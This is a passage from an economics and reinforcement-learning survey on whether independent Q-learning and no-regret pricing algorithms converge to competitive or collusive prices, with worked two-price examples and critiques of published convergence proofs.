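Suppose both firms in the example market experiment with prices around 0.9 for 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their prices are uncorrelated, so each firm estimates its slope correctly and cuts its price to about 0.73, the best reply to 0.9. Both make this cut at the same time, and because it is much larger than a typical experiment, it alone raises c from 0 to about 0.11. Each firm now thinks its customers are slightly less sensitive to price and charges 0.74. Each further period with both prices below their past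 averages adds to the correlation, and the price each firm calculates as best keeps rising until it meets the average of its past prices. If we ignore demand shocks, this happens at about 0.85, well above the competitive price.

Starting from a low price can lead even higher. If both firms experiment around 0.5, their first move is a joint increase. The resulting correlation raises the recommended price further, away from the past average, so the shared movement continues. Baek and colleagues prove that when the initial experiments are very small and both firms centre them on the same price, prices end up as follows:

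- at the monopoly price, if the firms started below the competitive price or above the monopoly price;
- at the starting price, if it was between the two.

They also prove that prices end above the competitive level if every firm's average initial price is above its best reply to the others' average, or if every firm's is below it. With two firms, these cases cover at least a quarter of the possible starting points. Larger initial experiments weaken the effect because they add more independent variation.

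Sellers ignore their rivals and experiment independently both in this model and in Wu and Zeevi's, where prices converge to the competitive price. The results differ because Wu and Zeevi's sellers keep experimenting, which eventually outweighs any shared movement in prices. A fixed set of early experiments cannot do this. Wu and Zeevi therefore treat the results of Baek and colleagues as complementary to their own analysis of insufficient exploration.

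High prices can also appear soon after sellers stop experimenting. Baek and colleagues simulated 801 rental homes in the Boston area, each priced by its own program, with renters' preferences based on earlier estimates. After 50 periods with experiments and 450 without, most rents were above the competitive benchmark for nearly all starting levels, and the exceptions were close to the benchmark. In separate runs with experiments centred 20% above or below the benchmark, rents were already above it five periods after the experiments ended. By comparison, Q-learners in the 2020 experiments needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Because the Boston simulation sets each home's cost so that observed rents count as competitive, it cannot test whether actual rents are already too high.

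## What does partial-information Nash Q-learning prove?

The paper on partial-information Nash Q-learning proves that if the learners' Q-values satisfy a particular set of equations, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. It also presents a broader theorem, that two learners who never see each other's actions will reach a Nash equilibrium, but the proof has several gaps and the theorem is false in at least one simple game. Both results matter for pricing because the method updates its Q-values exactly as an independent Q-learner does.

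### Nash Q-learning with full information

The method adapts an older one that needs much more information. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended Q-learning to stochastic games, in which the players' actions determine their payoffs and also influence which state comes next. Because a rival that learns is a moving target, Hu and Wellman put the rival's action into the table. Each entry is for a state and a pair of actions, a for the learner and b for the rival:

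Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [π + δ N(s′)]

To find N(s′), the learner treats the current Q-values in the new state as the payoffs of a one-period game, computes a Nash equilibrium of that game and uses its own payoff at that equilibrium. This requires the rival's Q-values, so the learner has to observe the rival's actions and payoffs and keep a second table to estimate those values. With two firms, 15 prices and last period's prices as the state, each table has 50,625 entries instead of 3,375.

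Hu and Wellman proved that the method converges if the learners never stop trying every action, their learning rates decline suitably, and the one-period games have a special form. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the last condition requires that the one-period games arising during learning all have a global optimum or all have a saddle point, and that both learners use that equilibrium in their updates. A global optimum is a pair of actions that gives both players their highest payoff. A saddle point is an equilibrium at which each player would gain if the other deviated.

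The two-price game shows why the learners must agree on an equilibrium. Suppose the state records last period's prices and the tables hold the values of grim trigger. After a period of high prices, the one-period game is worth 200 to each firm if both charge high and 80 if both charge low. If only one charges low, it gets 90 and the other gets 77. Both charging high is a global optimum, and both charging low is a saddle point. If one program uses the high-price equilibrium and its rival uses the low-price one, the first values the situation at 200 and the second at 80, and their tables no longer describe the same play.

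In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Shoham, Powers and Grenager objected that a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy the condition at every step, and that nobody can easily check this in advance. They also asked why players should learn to coordinate if an oracle has to tell them which equilibrium to use. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling found a counterexample to a lemma in the original 1998 version of the proof and proposed stronger assumptions under which it would hold.

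In practice, the method can converge even when its conditions don't hold. Hu and Wellman tested it in two games in which players move around a grid, both of which violated the condition on one-period games. According to Rawat, Nash Q-learning converged in every trial of the game with a single set of equilibrium Q-values, compared with 20% for independent Q-learning. In the other game, which had three such sets, it converged in 68–90% of trials.

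### The equations for a player who cannot see the opponent

*Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida, 2023) again leaves the opponent's action out of the Q-table. The game has two players and finitely many states and actions. Both players observe the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then receives its own payoff and observes the next state, but never learns the opponent's action or strategy.

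A strategy σ gives the probability of each action in each state. For player 1, the equations that Medhin and colleagues want the Q-values to satisfy are

Q<sub>1</sub>(s, a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> σ<sub>2</sub>(s, b) [π<sub>1</sub>(s, a, b) + δ Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a, b) V<sub>1</sub>(s′)]

V<sub>1</sub>(s′) = Σ<sub>a</sub> σ<sub>1</sub>(s′, a) Q<sub>1</sub>(s′, a)

where p is the probability of the next state. In every state, σ<sub>1</sub> must also give player 1 the highest average Q-value that any strategy could. Player 2 has matching equations. The first line averages over what the opponent might do, so each player's table needs only the player's own actions.

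The two firms playing grim trigger in the two-price game satisfy these equations. Each firm's table is:

| Last period's prices | Q(high) | Q(low) |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200 | 14 + 0.95 × 80 = 90 |
| Any others | 1 + 0.95 × 80 = 77 | 4 + 0.95 × 80 = 80 |

The best entry is high in the first row and low in the second, which is what grim trigger prescribes.

Medhin and colleagues prove that any solution of the equations is a full-information Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its strategy, even if it knew the other's. The proof is short and sound. Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed and depends only on the state, the equations are the standard test for an optimal policy. Because they hold in every state, no deviation of any length would benefit the player. When both players' strategies satisfy the equations, each is a best reply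 to the other.

The result does not identify a unique equilibrium, because always charging low and win-stay, lose-shift both satisfy the same equations. It also does not show whether learners will find a solution.

### Is the state dependence spurious?

In a repeated pricing game, last period's prices do not affect current profits. Medhin and colleagues discuss games like this, where the state does not affect payoffs, and warn of "spurious state dependence": players may learn strategies that vary with the state and are not an equilibrium of the one-period game. They call this an artifact of learning and suggest that a player with better information might consider the strategies suboptimal.

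Grim trigger fits the description because the firms' prices depend on a state that has no effect on profits, and both firms charging high prices is not an equilibrium of the one-period game. But the proposition implies that a better-informed firm could not profit by deviating alone, because any solution is also an equilibrium of the larger game in which the state records past prices and future profits count.

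In a pricing game, the dependence that Medhin and colleagues call spurious is the mechanism behind tacit collusion, because it lets tomorrow's price respond to a cut today. If the state were the weather, which no firm's price can change, a price cut would have no effect on later play, and both firms would charge the low price in every state.

### The same update as independent Q-learning

To find a solution, Medhin and colleagues have each player update one entry per period:

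Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ Σ<sub>a′</sub> σ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′)]

The player must choose σ to maximize the sum given its current Q-values. The sum is a weighted average of those Q-values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest only if all the weight is on the highest entry or on entries tied for highest. The sum is therefore max Q(s′), and the formula is identical to the ordinary Q-learning update. Medhin and colleagues write a maximum in parts of the proof. In their first simulation, they solved four linear programs per step to find σ, although picking the largest entry in a row of the table would have given the same value.

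Shoham and colleagues had described this formula in 2003 as the simplest way to apply Q-learning to a stochastic game. They considered it unmotivated, because its Q-values ignore the other players' actions and the maximum is no longer a sensible estimate of the next state's value. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which two agents observe the state and each runs Q-learning, and calls it by its usual name, independent Q-learning.

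| | Nash Q-learning | Partial-information Nash Q-learning | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner observes | State, both actions, both payoffs | State, own action, own payoff | State, own action, own payoff |
| What an entry covers | State and both actions | State and own action | State and own action |
| Value given to the next state | Own payoff in a computed equilibrium | Highest own Q-value | Highest own Q-value |

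A valid convergence theorem for the 2023 method would therefore also apply to independent Q-learning in every finite two-player game. Rawat's comparison of algorithms, published three years later, still lists independent Q-learning as not convergent.

### Does the pricing market fit the framework?

The two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020 is a game of this type. The common state is the pair of prices from last period, profits are bounded, and the next state is the pair of prices the firms charge now. The method's "partial information" is therefore compatible with perfect monitoring, in which each firm sees its rival's price one period late.

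Courthoud's blind learners do not fit, because each has a private state. Two memoryless learners do fit, as a game with a single state.

The theorem also requires that the learning rates for every entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets this requirement because its terms add up to infinity and their squares to about 1.64. In the case they studied most closely, Calvano and colleagues kept the rate at 0.15, which doesn't meet it, because each update adds 0.0225 to the sum of squares and the sum grows without limit.

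The programs' exploration also breaks the theorem's conditions. With β at 0.000004, a program would make only about 250,000 random choices even if it ran forever, so it would eventually stop trying most prices in most states. The programs still settled, but even a correct theorem could not have guaranteed that they settled on an equilibrium.

### Where the convergence proof fails

Medhin and colleagues first show that the squared changes in the Q-values from one period to the next have a finite sum, and conclude that the Q-values must converge. This does not follow. The sequence sin(log t) changes by at most 1/t from period t to t + 1, so its squared changes also have a finite sum, but it oscillates between −1 and 1 forever, with each full cycle lasting about 535 times as long as the one before.

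A finite sum of the unsquared changes would have been enough to show that the estimates converge. But the step-size condition requires the learning rates to sum to infinity so that the estimates can move as far as they need to from a bad starting point, and this also allows them to keep moving without settling.

Learners in games can fail to converge even when their updates shrink over time. Under fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past actions, and that average moves by at most about 1/t in period t. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 in which play cycles indefinitely, with each cycle longer than the last. Medhin and colleagues mention that fictitious play often has trouble converging, but their argument does not rule out the same problem in their own method.

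The next step compares the learned Q-values with a second set of values, which the authors recalculate every period from the opponent's current strategy. They claim that the gap between the two sets follows

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + α × error

Subtracting one update from the other actually leaves an extra term:

(1 − α) × (old comparison value − new comparison value)

Shrinking α barely reduces this term. It vanishes only if the comparison values have stopped changing, which generally requires the opponent to have stopped changing its strategy.

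In the two-price game without memory, suppose a rival has always charged the high price, and the learned value and the comparison value of the low price are both 280. The rival then switches to the low price. The comparison value drops at once to 4 + 0.95 × 280 = 270 and keeps falling. A program with a learning rate of 0.01 that charges the low price reduces its learned value only to 279.9. The lemma leaves out this gap between the two values, which is the moving-target problem again.

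### Greedy choice and mixed strategies

The step-size condition also implies that each player tries every action in every state infinitely often. The basic algorithm does not ensure this, because a player always chooses from the actions with the highest Q-value. Suppose two memoryless programs in the two-price game start with every Q-value at zero and break ties at random. All profits are positive, so the first price a program charges gets a positive Q-value while the other stays at zero. Each program then repeats its first price forever. The only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price, and the chance that they start there is one in four.

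These runs violate the theorem's assumptions, so they do not refute it, but they show that the assumptions can fail for the algorithm as written. A designer could add exploration that fades slowly, but the players would then use strategies that the proof does not cover.

The theorem guarantees only that some subsequence of the strategies converges. This means the players come close to a certain equilibrium pair of strategies again and again, but may do something else in between. An owner who inspected the programs on a given day would not know whether they were near the equilibrium.

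Even this weak guarantee fails in some games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show each side with probability one half. But a player who always chooses the side with the higher Q-value can mix only when the two values are exactly equal, and for almost all starting values this never happens. The player therefore shows one side with certainty in every round, and no sequence of such strategies approaches an even mixture.

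The players nevertheless meet the theorem's requirements if the starting values lie between the worst and best possible totals. Whoever is losing lowers its estimate for the side it is showing until it switches. The other player then starts to lose and eventually switches too, so both keep trying both sides. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for this game. Each player might still show heads in about half of all periods over time, but proving that would require a different theorem, about averages. The objection does not carry over directly to pricing games like the two-price game, which have some equilibria without random choices.

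### What remains without the theorem

No corrected proof seems to have appeared since February 2023. Seven months after the paper, *Independent Learning Dynamics for Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, 2023) still listed as open whether reasonable independent learning rules converge to Nash equilibrium in stochastic games. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that, for Q-learning with no information about other players, researchers have shown convergence only in two-player games that are zero-sum or have a common payoff. Sound guarantees exist for other methods and narrower classes of game, such as the result in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), which requires a stability condition.

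The proposition does not depend on the failed lemmas, and it gives experimenters a usable test of whether two trained programs are in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's best-reply audit amounts to this test, and almost none of their pairs passed. Stable prices are therefore poor evidence that Q-learners have solved the equations.

### What the simulations tested

Medhin and colleagues ran three simulations, none of them a pricing game. The first was a randomly generated game with 10 states, in which player 1 had five actions and player 2 had seven. Player 1's payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Player 2's payoffs were weighted averages of player 1's payoffs (80%) and new random numbers (20%). The learning rate fell from 1 to 1/16 over 4,000 steps. They report that the learned strategies formed a Nash equilibrium. They show the strategies for only one state, in which each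 player chose a single action with certainty.

Coordination is unusually easy in such a game because the mixing formula implies a correlation of about 0.97 between the players' payoffs, so what is good for one is nearly always good for the other. In the two-price game the correlation is about −0.64, since the largest gain for one firm comes from undercutting the other. Good results in the random game are therefore weak evidence that the method would find an equilibrium between competitors. The printed algorithm also does not specify the starting Q-values, even though without exploration they determine which actions the players ever try.

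The other two simulations replaced the table with a neural network trained on stored past experience, so the theorem does not cover them, as the authors acknowledge. One was Leduc poker, a simplified game played with six cards, in which each player has one private card and both share a third. Two copies of the method earned rewards comparable to those of two players trained by neural fictitious self-play, an established method for such games, though the learning was more volatile. Comparable rewards do not show that the strategies were near an equilibrium, because two players with similar weaknesses can earn similar amounts against each other. Measuring how much a best reply could win against each strategy would have been more informative.

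The last game, Gridworld, is a version of the grid games that Hu and Wellman used. Two players start in opposite lower corners and try to reach their own targets in the top row. A player earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 0.5 points for bumping into the other player or the edge. The episode ends as soon as one player arrives, so both do best by arriving together, for a total of 20. After about 6,000 episodes the players were doing this, and the paper reports that they reached this equilibrium 100% of the time.

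Gridworld also rewards coordination more than rivalry, and the training procedure helps the players coordinate. In the printed algorithm, a single random number decides whether both players explore, so they always explore in the same periods, while independent learners have no such shared signal. Among memoryless pricing programs, exploring at the same time was one way both could leave the low price together.

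Medhin and colleagues repeated the Gridworld test with "blind" players, who see only their own location. These players did not converge and reached the equilibrium only about 15% of the time. The successful players saw both locations, so their "partial information" usually revealed the opponent's last move through its change in position, much as last period's prices reveal rivals' actions in the 2020 pricing experiments.

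## What else is guaranteed for learners that cannot see rivals' actions?

Several kinds of learners provably reach an equilibrium without seeing their rivals' actions. Each proof restricts the game, changes the learning rule or guarantees something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. The results that fit pricing best cover learners without memory, which reach the competitive price if every seller uses a suitable rule. Prices can still end up high if one seller learns and its rival exploits how it learns.

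### Why no simple rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied "uncoupled" learning rules, which do not use other players' payoffs. Such a rule may use the player's own payoffs and even the other players' current strategies, which is more than a Q-learner sees. They proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

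One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a circle. Each chooses between two actions and wins 1 by choosing differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose players 2 and 3 do this, but player 1 chooses its first action 51% of the time. A rule that leads to equilibrium should move player 1 back to 50%. But if player 3 won 1.04 instead of 1 for one of the two kinds of mismatch, 51% would be player 1's equilibrium strategy, and the rule should leave it there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule has to leave player 1 at 51% in both. By the same argument, the other two players don't correct their own deviations either, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that the players' reactions to one another cannot make the equilibrium stable.

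The theorem covers deterministic rules that change strategies smoothly in continuous time, based only on the current strategies. It does not cover random search. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found a random rule that leads play to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, in every game that has one. Each player repeats its action if everyone made the same choices in the last two rounds and its own action is a best reply to the others. Otherwise it picks at random.

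Two firms using this rule in the two-price game would settle on the low price after about 17 periods on average. With 15 prices and a single one-period equilibrium, they would need about 50,000 periods. But the rule requires players to see each other's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell expect that players who saw only their own payoffs would have to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium. At best, play would then probably be near an equilibrium at any given time.

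Q-learning is uncoupled, but the 2003 theorem does not rule out its convergence, because Q-learners explore at random and store Q-values as well as a current strategy. The theorem also does not rule out guarantees in special classes of games. In a zero-sum game, for example, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each player can infer the opponent's payoffs from its own.

### Q-learners in special classes of games

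In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins (2005) studied memoryless learners that see only their own payoffs. They found that such learners generally cannot play a Nash equilibrium but can reach a Nash distribution. There, each player gives a "smooth" best response to the other, with more probability on better actions but never all of it on one. In the two-price game, if the odds of charging low rather than high are e<sup>d</sup> to 1, where d is the expected difference in profit, both firms charge low about 95% of the time in the Nash distribution. Leslie and Collins proved convergence for two-player games that are zero-sum or in which both players receive the same payoff.

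*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to two-player zero-sum games with several states. Each player sees the state and its own payoff, and need not know that it has an opponent. It updates the Q-values for its own actions quickly and its estimate of each state's value slowly. Because the state values barely change in the short run, the players face nearly the same one-period game each time they return to a state, so their Q-values can adjust to the opponent's strategy.

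If play keeps returning to every state and the randomness in the players' choices fades slowly enough, the state values converge to their equilibrium values, and the time averages of the players' strategies converge to an equilibrium. Because the guarantee for strategies concerns averages, it avoids the problem that matching pennies poses for the theorem of Medhin and colleagues.

Neither proof covers the two-price game, which is not zero-sum and gives the firms different payoffs when one undercuts the other. But both methods divide the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action, so a rarely chosen action gets a larger update and all actions are updated at the same average speed. Banchio and Mantegazza's result for such learners suggests that this adjustment would prevent spontaneous coupling and lead memoryless firms to the low price.

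### Taking turns to learn and to change strategy

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) addresses the moving-target problem by having all learners keep their strategies fixed during each phase, apart from occasional experiments. The learners see the state and their own actions and payoffs, and they run ordinary Q-learning within the phase. Each faces a stationary environment, so its Q-values become accurate if the phase is long enough. At the end of the phase, a learner whose strategy is not close to a best reply either switches to one that is or, with some probability, keeps its current strategy for another phase. This lets one learner adjust while the other waits.

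The method works in weakly acyclic games. In these games, the players can reach an equilibrium from any pair of deterministic strategies by switching one at a time, always to a best reply that improves on the old strategy. If experiments are rare enough and the phases grow long enough, the learners' strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

The two-price game meets the condition, but what the guarantee implies for prices depends on the state:

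- **No state.** Low is the best reply to everything, so both firms end up charging the low price.
- **A public record of whether both firms charged high last period.** Grim trigger is the best reply to grim trigger, and always charging low is the best reply to every other strategy. The firms can therefore end up with both playing grim trigger or with both always charging low.

Arslan and Yüksel simulated a similar prisoner's dilemma in which the record was wrong 30% of the time. This game also had one cooperative equilibrium and one in which both players always defected. With phases of 10 periods, the learners' strategies were in equilibrium 26% of the time. That share rose to 78% with 50 periods, 93% with 100 and 99% with 1,000.

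This is the most relevant Q-learning guarantee for firms that respond to past prices, and it allows tacit collusion. It is hard to apply to a market, though. The players in the simulation had only two states and two actions, and a Q-table with 3,375 entries would need much longer phases. None of these papers shows that the 15-price market of the 2020 experiments is weakly acyclic. The learners also have to keep their strategies fixed during the same periods, which Sayin and colleagues regard as a form of coordination. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) studies learners that do not synchronize these periods.

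### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Other guarantees concern a learner's regret, which is how much more the best single price would have earned on average against the prices its rivals actually charged. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever its rivals do. Regret ignores retaliation, so two firms that sustain the high price with grim trigger each have a regret of 4, because the low price would have earned 14 instead of 10 against the rival's recorded prices.

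If all players have no regret, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action while the others kept to the pattern. Every Nash equilibrium of the one-period game is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a coarse correlated equilibrium also allows players to vary their actions together.

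In the two-price game, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both firms to charge low, because a firm always earns at least 3 less by charging high than by charging low. With more prices, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include high ones. Suppose two sellers with no costs offer identical products, each at a price of 3, 5 or 8. One buyer per period pays the lower price, and the sellers split the revenue if they tie. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 3, which earns each of them 1.5.

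Now suppose both charge 8 in half of all periods and 3 in the other half, always matching. Each averages 2.75. Against the same sequence of rival prices, a single price would have earned:

- 2.25 if the seller always charged 3;
- 2.5 if it always charged 5;
- 2 if it always charged 8.

Neither seller has any regret, although the buyer pays 5.5 on average. The pattern is not a Nash equilibrium, because a seller that knew its rival was about to charge 8 could charge 5 and earn 5 instead of 4. This missed opportunity does not count as regret, because regret is measured only against charging the same price in every period.

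Under a stricter test, a seller has swap regret if it would have done better by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Replacing every 8 with a 5 would have raised the seller's average to 3.25, so it has swap regret. If no player has swap regret, the record of play approaches the narrower set of correlated equilibria.

### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends these ideas to games with states. Each learner sees the state and its own payoff, keeps one value per state, and uses a no-regret bandit algorithm to choose its action in each state. This leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, it leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, or a correlated one if the bandit algorithm has no swap regret. A general guarantee of Nash equilibrium would be much harder to obtain, because even a central computer given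 the whole game probably cannot always find such an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

V-learning's guarantee does not cover the last strategies the learners used, so a firm that kept its program's latest strategy would not have the guarantee. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses a variant of the method, constructs the guaranteed strategies by picking a random point in the training history. The learners have to share this random draw because their actions may be correlated.

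V-learning is also designed for games with a fixed number of periods. This matters for collusion because firms cannot punish a price cut made in the last period. In a two-price game of known length, both firms would therefore charge the low price in the last period. That removes the threat of punishment in the period before, and so on back to the start, so grim trigger is not a Nash equilibrium of that game.

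*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and some total of the others' actions, as in markets where firms choose how much to produce. The paper also guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium and leaves Nash equilibrium to future work.

The guarantees differ in what converges as well as in the games they cover:

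| Method | Games covered | What converges, and to what | In the two-price game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie and Collins | Two players, no state, zero-sum or equal payoffs | Current strategies, to a Nash distribution | Not covered |
| Sayin and colleagues | Two players, zero-sum | State values and average strategies, to Nash equilibrium | Not covered |
| Arslan and Yüksel | Weakly acyclic | Current strategies, to Nash equilibrium | Low without a state, high or low with a record of past prices |
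| Jin and colleagues | Any finite game of fixed length | A mixture of past strategies, to coarse correlated equilibrium | Low if the game lasts one period |

### Bandit algorithms that reach the competitive price

Coarse correlated equilibria can include high prices, but many common no-regret algorithms do not reach the high-price equilibria when sellers compete on price. Bichler and colleagues proved this for mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose a price if another would have earned clearly more on average so far.

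The three-price market shows why. Under the matching pattern, a seller would have earned 2.5 by always charging 5 but only 2 by always charging 8, so a mean-based seller would stop charging 8. Charging 8 is never the best reply, whatever the seller expects its rival to do. Once both sellers have stopped charging 8, charging 3 earns more than charging 5 against either remaining price, so both end up charging 3.

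Bichler and colleagues extended this reasoning to markets with many prices and identical sellers. In all three demand models they covered, including the logit model used in the 2020 experiments, prices converge to a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game or to neighbouring prices on the grid.

Exp3, one of the algorithms they cover, needs only the seller's own profits. It chooses prices at random, favouring those with higher estimated past profits. It divides the profit from each price it charges by the probability of choosing that price, which makes up for the periods in which it charged other prices. According to a bound that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* cites, a seller with 15 prices would have an expected regret of at most 17% of the highest possible profit after 10,000 periods, and 1.7% after a million.

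The proof does not cover memoryless Q-learners, because their estimates can go out of date. But being unable to see rivals' prices is not enough to explain why these learners charge high prices, since Exp3 has no more information about its rivals than they do.

### High prices when only one seller learns

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, also found that two sellers using mean-based no-regret algorithms reach the competitive price in a market where the cheaper seller serves everyone. The outcome changes if one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and its rival then chooses the most profitable pricing policy against that algorithm.

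In the three-price market, suppose the rival charges 5 in three periods out of four and 8 in the fourth, at random and without ever reacting to the learner. The learner would average

- 3 by always charging 3;
- 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125 by always charging 5;
- 0.25 × 4 = 1 by always charging 8.

The learner therefore settles on 5, and the buyer pays 5 in every period. The learner earns 3.125 and the rival 1.875, compared with 1.5 each at the competitive price. The learner can discover this from its own profits alone because the rival's behaviour never changes.

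Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any no-regret learner in markets where total demand is fixed, though they assume that sellers can observe each other's prices. Even if the rival does not find its best policy, both sellers receive a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue as long as the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The fractions in the proofs are small, but numerical results suggest that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level.

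These results suggest that high prices can arise with neither threats nor a failure to optimise. The learner is charging its best price, and the rival's policy contains no threat. But the learner does respond to undercutting. If the rival switched to charging 3 in every period, it would earn 3 at first, until the learner found that 5 was no longer profitable and cut its price too. Both would then earn 1.5.

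A learner that goes by average past profits can be slow to react when its history is long. After 12,000 periods of the original policy, it would take about 1,000 periods to switch, and the rival would profit in the meantime. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that a rival cannot exploit a learner without swap regret in this way, and in the long run can earn no more than it could by committing to a fixed policy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if one seller uses such a learner and the other draws its prices from a certain fixed mix, neither has a reason to change its algorithm, and prices stay near the monopoly level.

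The high price still depends on the two sellers using different kinds of algorithms. If the rival in the three-price market also used a mean-based learner, its profit would fall from 1.875 to 1.5. A seller that understands its competitor's algorithm therefore has a reason not to copy it.

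## Does convergence to an equilibrium tell us which one?

Convergence to an equilibrium predicts a price only if every equilibrium has the same price. In the two-price game with last period's prices as the state, a valid convergence theorem would allow either competitive prices forever or monopoly prices forever. Which one the programs reach depends on their starting values, how they explore, how fast they learn and what their state records.

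### Three solutions to the same equations

The equations of Medhin and colleagues require each Q-value to be correct given the rival's strategy, and each firm to choose the price with the highest Q-value. If both firms use the same strategy and neither randomises, three strategies meet these requirements in the two-price game:

| Strategy of both firms | Last period's prices | Q(high) | Q(low) | Price charged |
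|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Any | 77 | 80 | Low |
| Grim trigger | Both high | 200 | 90 | High |
| Grim trigger | Any others | 77 | 80 | Low |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Same price | 200 | 198.3 | High |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Different prices | 185.3 | 194 | Low |

The values for win-stay, lose-shift, which the literature also calls Pavlov, follow from the one-period price war:

- After matching prices, charging high earns 10 forever, which is worth 200.
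- After different prices, both firms charge low once and then return to high, which is worth 4 + 0.95 × 200 = 194.
- A firm that undercuts after matching prices gets 14 + 0.95 × 194 = 198.3.
- A firm that charges high after different prices earns 1 while its rival charges low, and the price war lasts another period. This is worth 1 + 0.95 × 194 = 185.3.

In every row, the firm charges the price with the higher value. The profit gain is 0% under the always-low strategy and 100% under the other two. Medhin and colleagues acknowledge that their equations can have several solutions, and that even fully informed players would have to agree on an equilibrium or have one assigned to them.

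The prediction is much more specific without a state, because always pricing low is then the only solution. A valid theorem would therefore rule out collusion between memoryless programs, and persistent high prices would show that one of its conditions had failed. For example, the learning rate never shrinks in the coupled programs that Banchio and Mantegazza analysed, and the programs that Asker and colleagues studied stopped trying most prices.

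### Every strict equilibrium can hold the programs

A more limited convergence theorem confirms that we can infer little about prices from convergence. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies independent Q-learners that remember a fixed number of past periods. Its theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which any deviation leaves a firm worse off. If the learners start with Q-tables close enough to those of a strict equilibrium, and their learning rates are small and shrink with each visit to an entry, their preferred prices will probably never change.

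All three equilibria in the table are strict, because no row contains a tie. Programs that start near one of them can therefore stay near it. The theorem also covers programs that see only a public signal, such as the market price, if the equilibrium is strict and depends only on recent signals.

If firms are patient enough and remember enough past periods, strict equilibria can approximate almost every outcome that the folk theorem allows. In the two-price game, firm A could undercut firm B in every second period and charge the high price in the others, while B always charges the high price. A would earn 12 per period on average and B would earn 5.5. B could accept this because the alternative is a price war, which pays only 4. Independent learners that started near such an arrangement could stay there.

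Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest measuring each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting tables from which learning leads to it. An equilibrium with a large basin would be a likely outcome if the starting tables were random. They leave that measurement to future work, so their theorem shows which outcomes can last but not how often each occurs.

### How one starting value can decide the price

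Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) followed the learning process from start to finish in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They assumed self-play, in which both firms use a single shared Q-table. The programs remember last period's prices but start by charging a low price whatever those prices were. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the programs still reach win-stay, lose-shift if certain starting values are optimistic, meaning higher than the profits that competition would bring.

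In the two-price game, the value of charging high has to start

- between 80 and about 138.5 after both firms charged low;
- between about 138.5 and 200 after both charged high, and above the value of charging low after both charged low.

Permanent competition is worth 80 and permanent cooperation is worth 200. The middle figure is the value when both firms alternate in step between the low and high prices, starting with the low price.

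Suppose the table starts with these values, the learning rate is 0.1, and nobody explores:

| Last period's prices | Q(high) | Q(low) |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 120 | 130 |
| Both high | 160 | 170 |
| Different | Below Q(low) | Above Q(high) |

1. Both firms charge low and earn 4. The value of charging low after both charged low sinks toward 80, and after 45 periods it falls below 120.
2. The firms now charge high after both charged low, but still charge low after both charged high, so they alternate. Within six periods, the value of charging low after both charged high drops from 170 to below 160.
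3. From then on, both firms charge high after any matching prices. They earn 10 in every period, and the value of charging high rises toward 200.

If the entry that started at 120 had started at 79 instead, the value of charging low would never have fallen below it, and both firms would have charged low forever. Changing that one starting value cuts the profit gain from 100% to zero, although both outcomes are equilibria.

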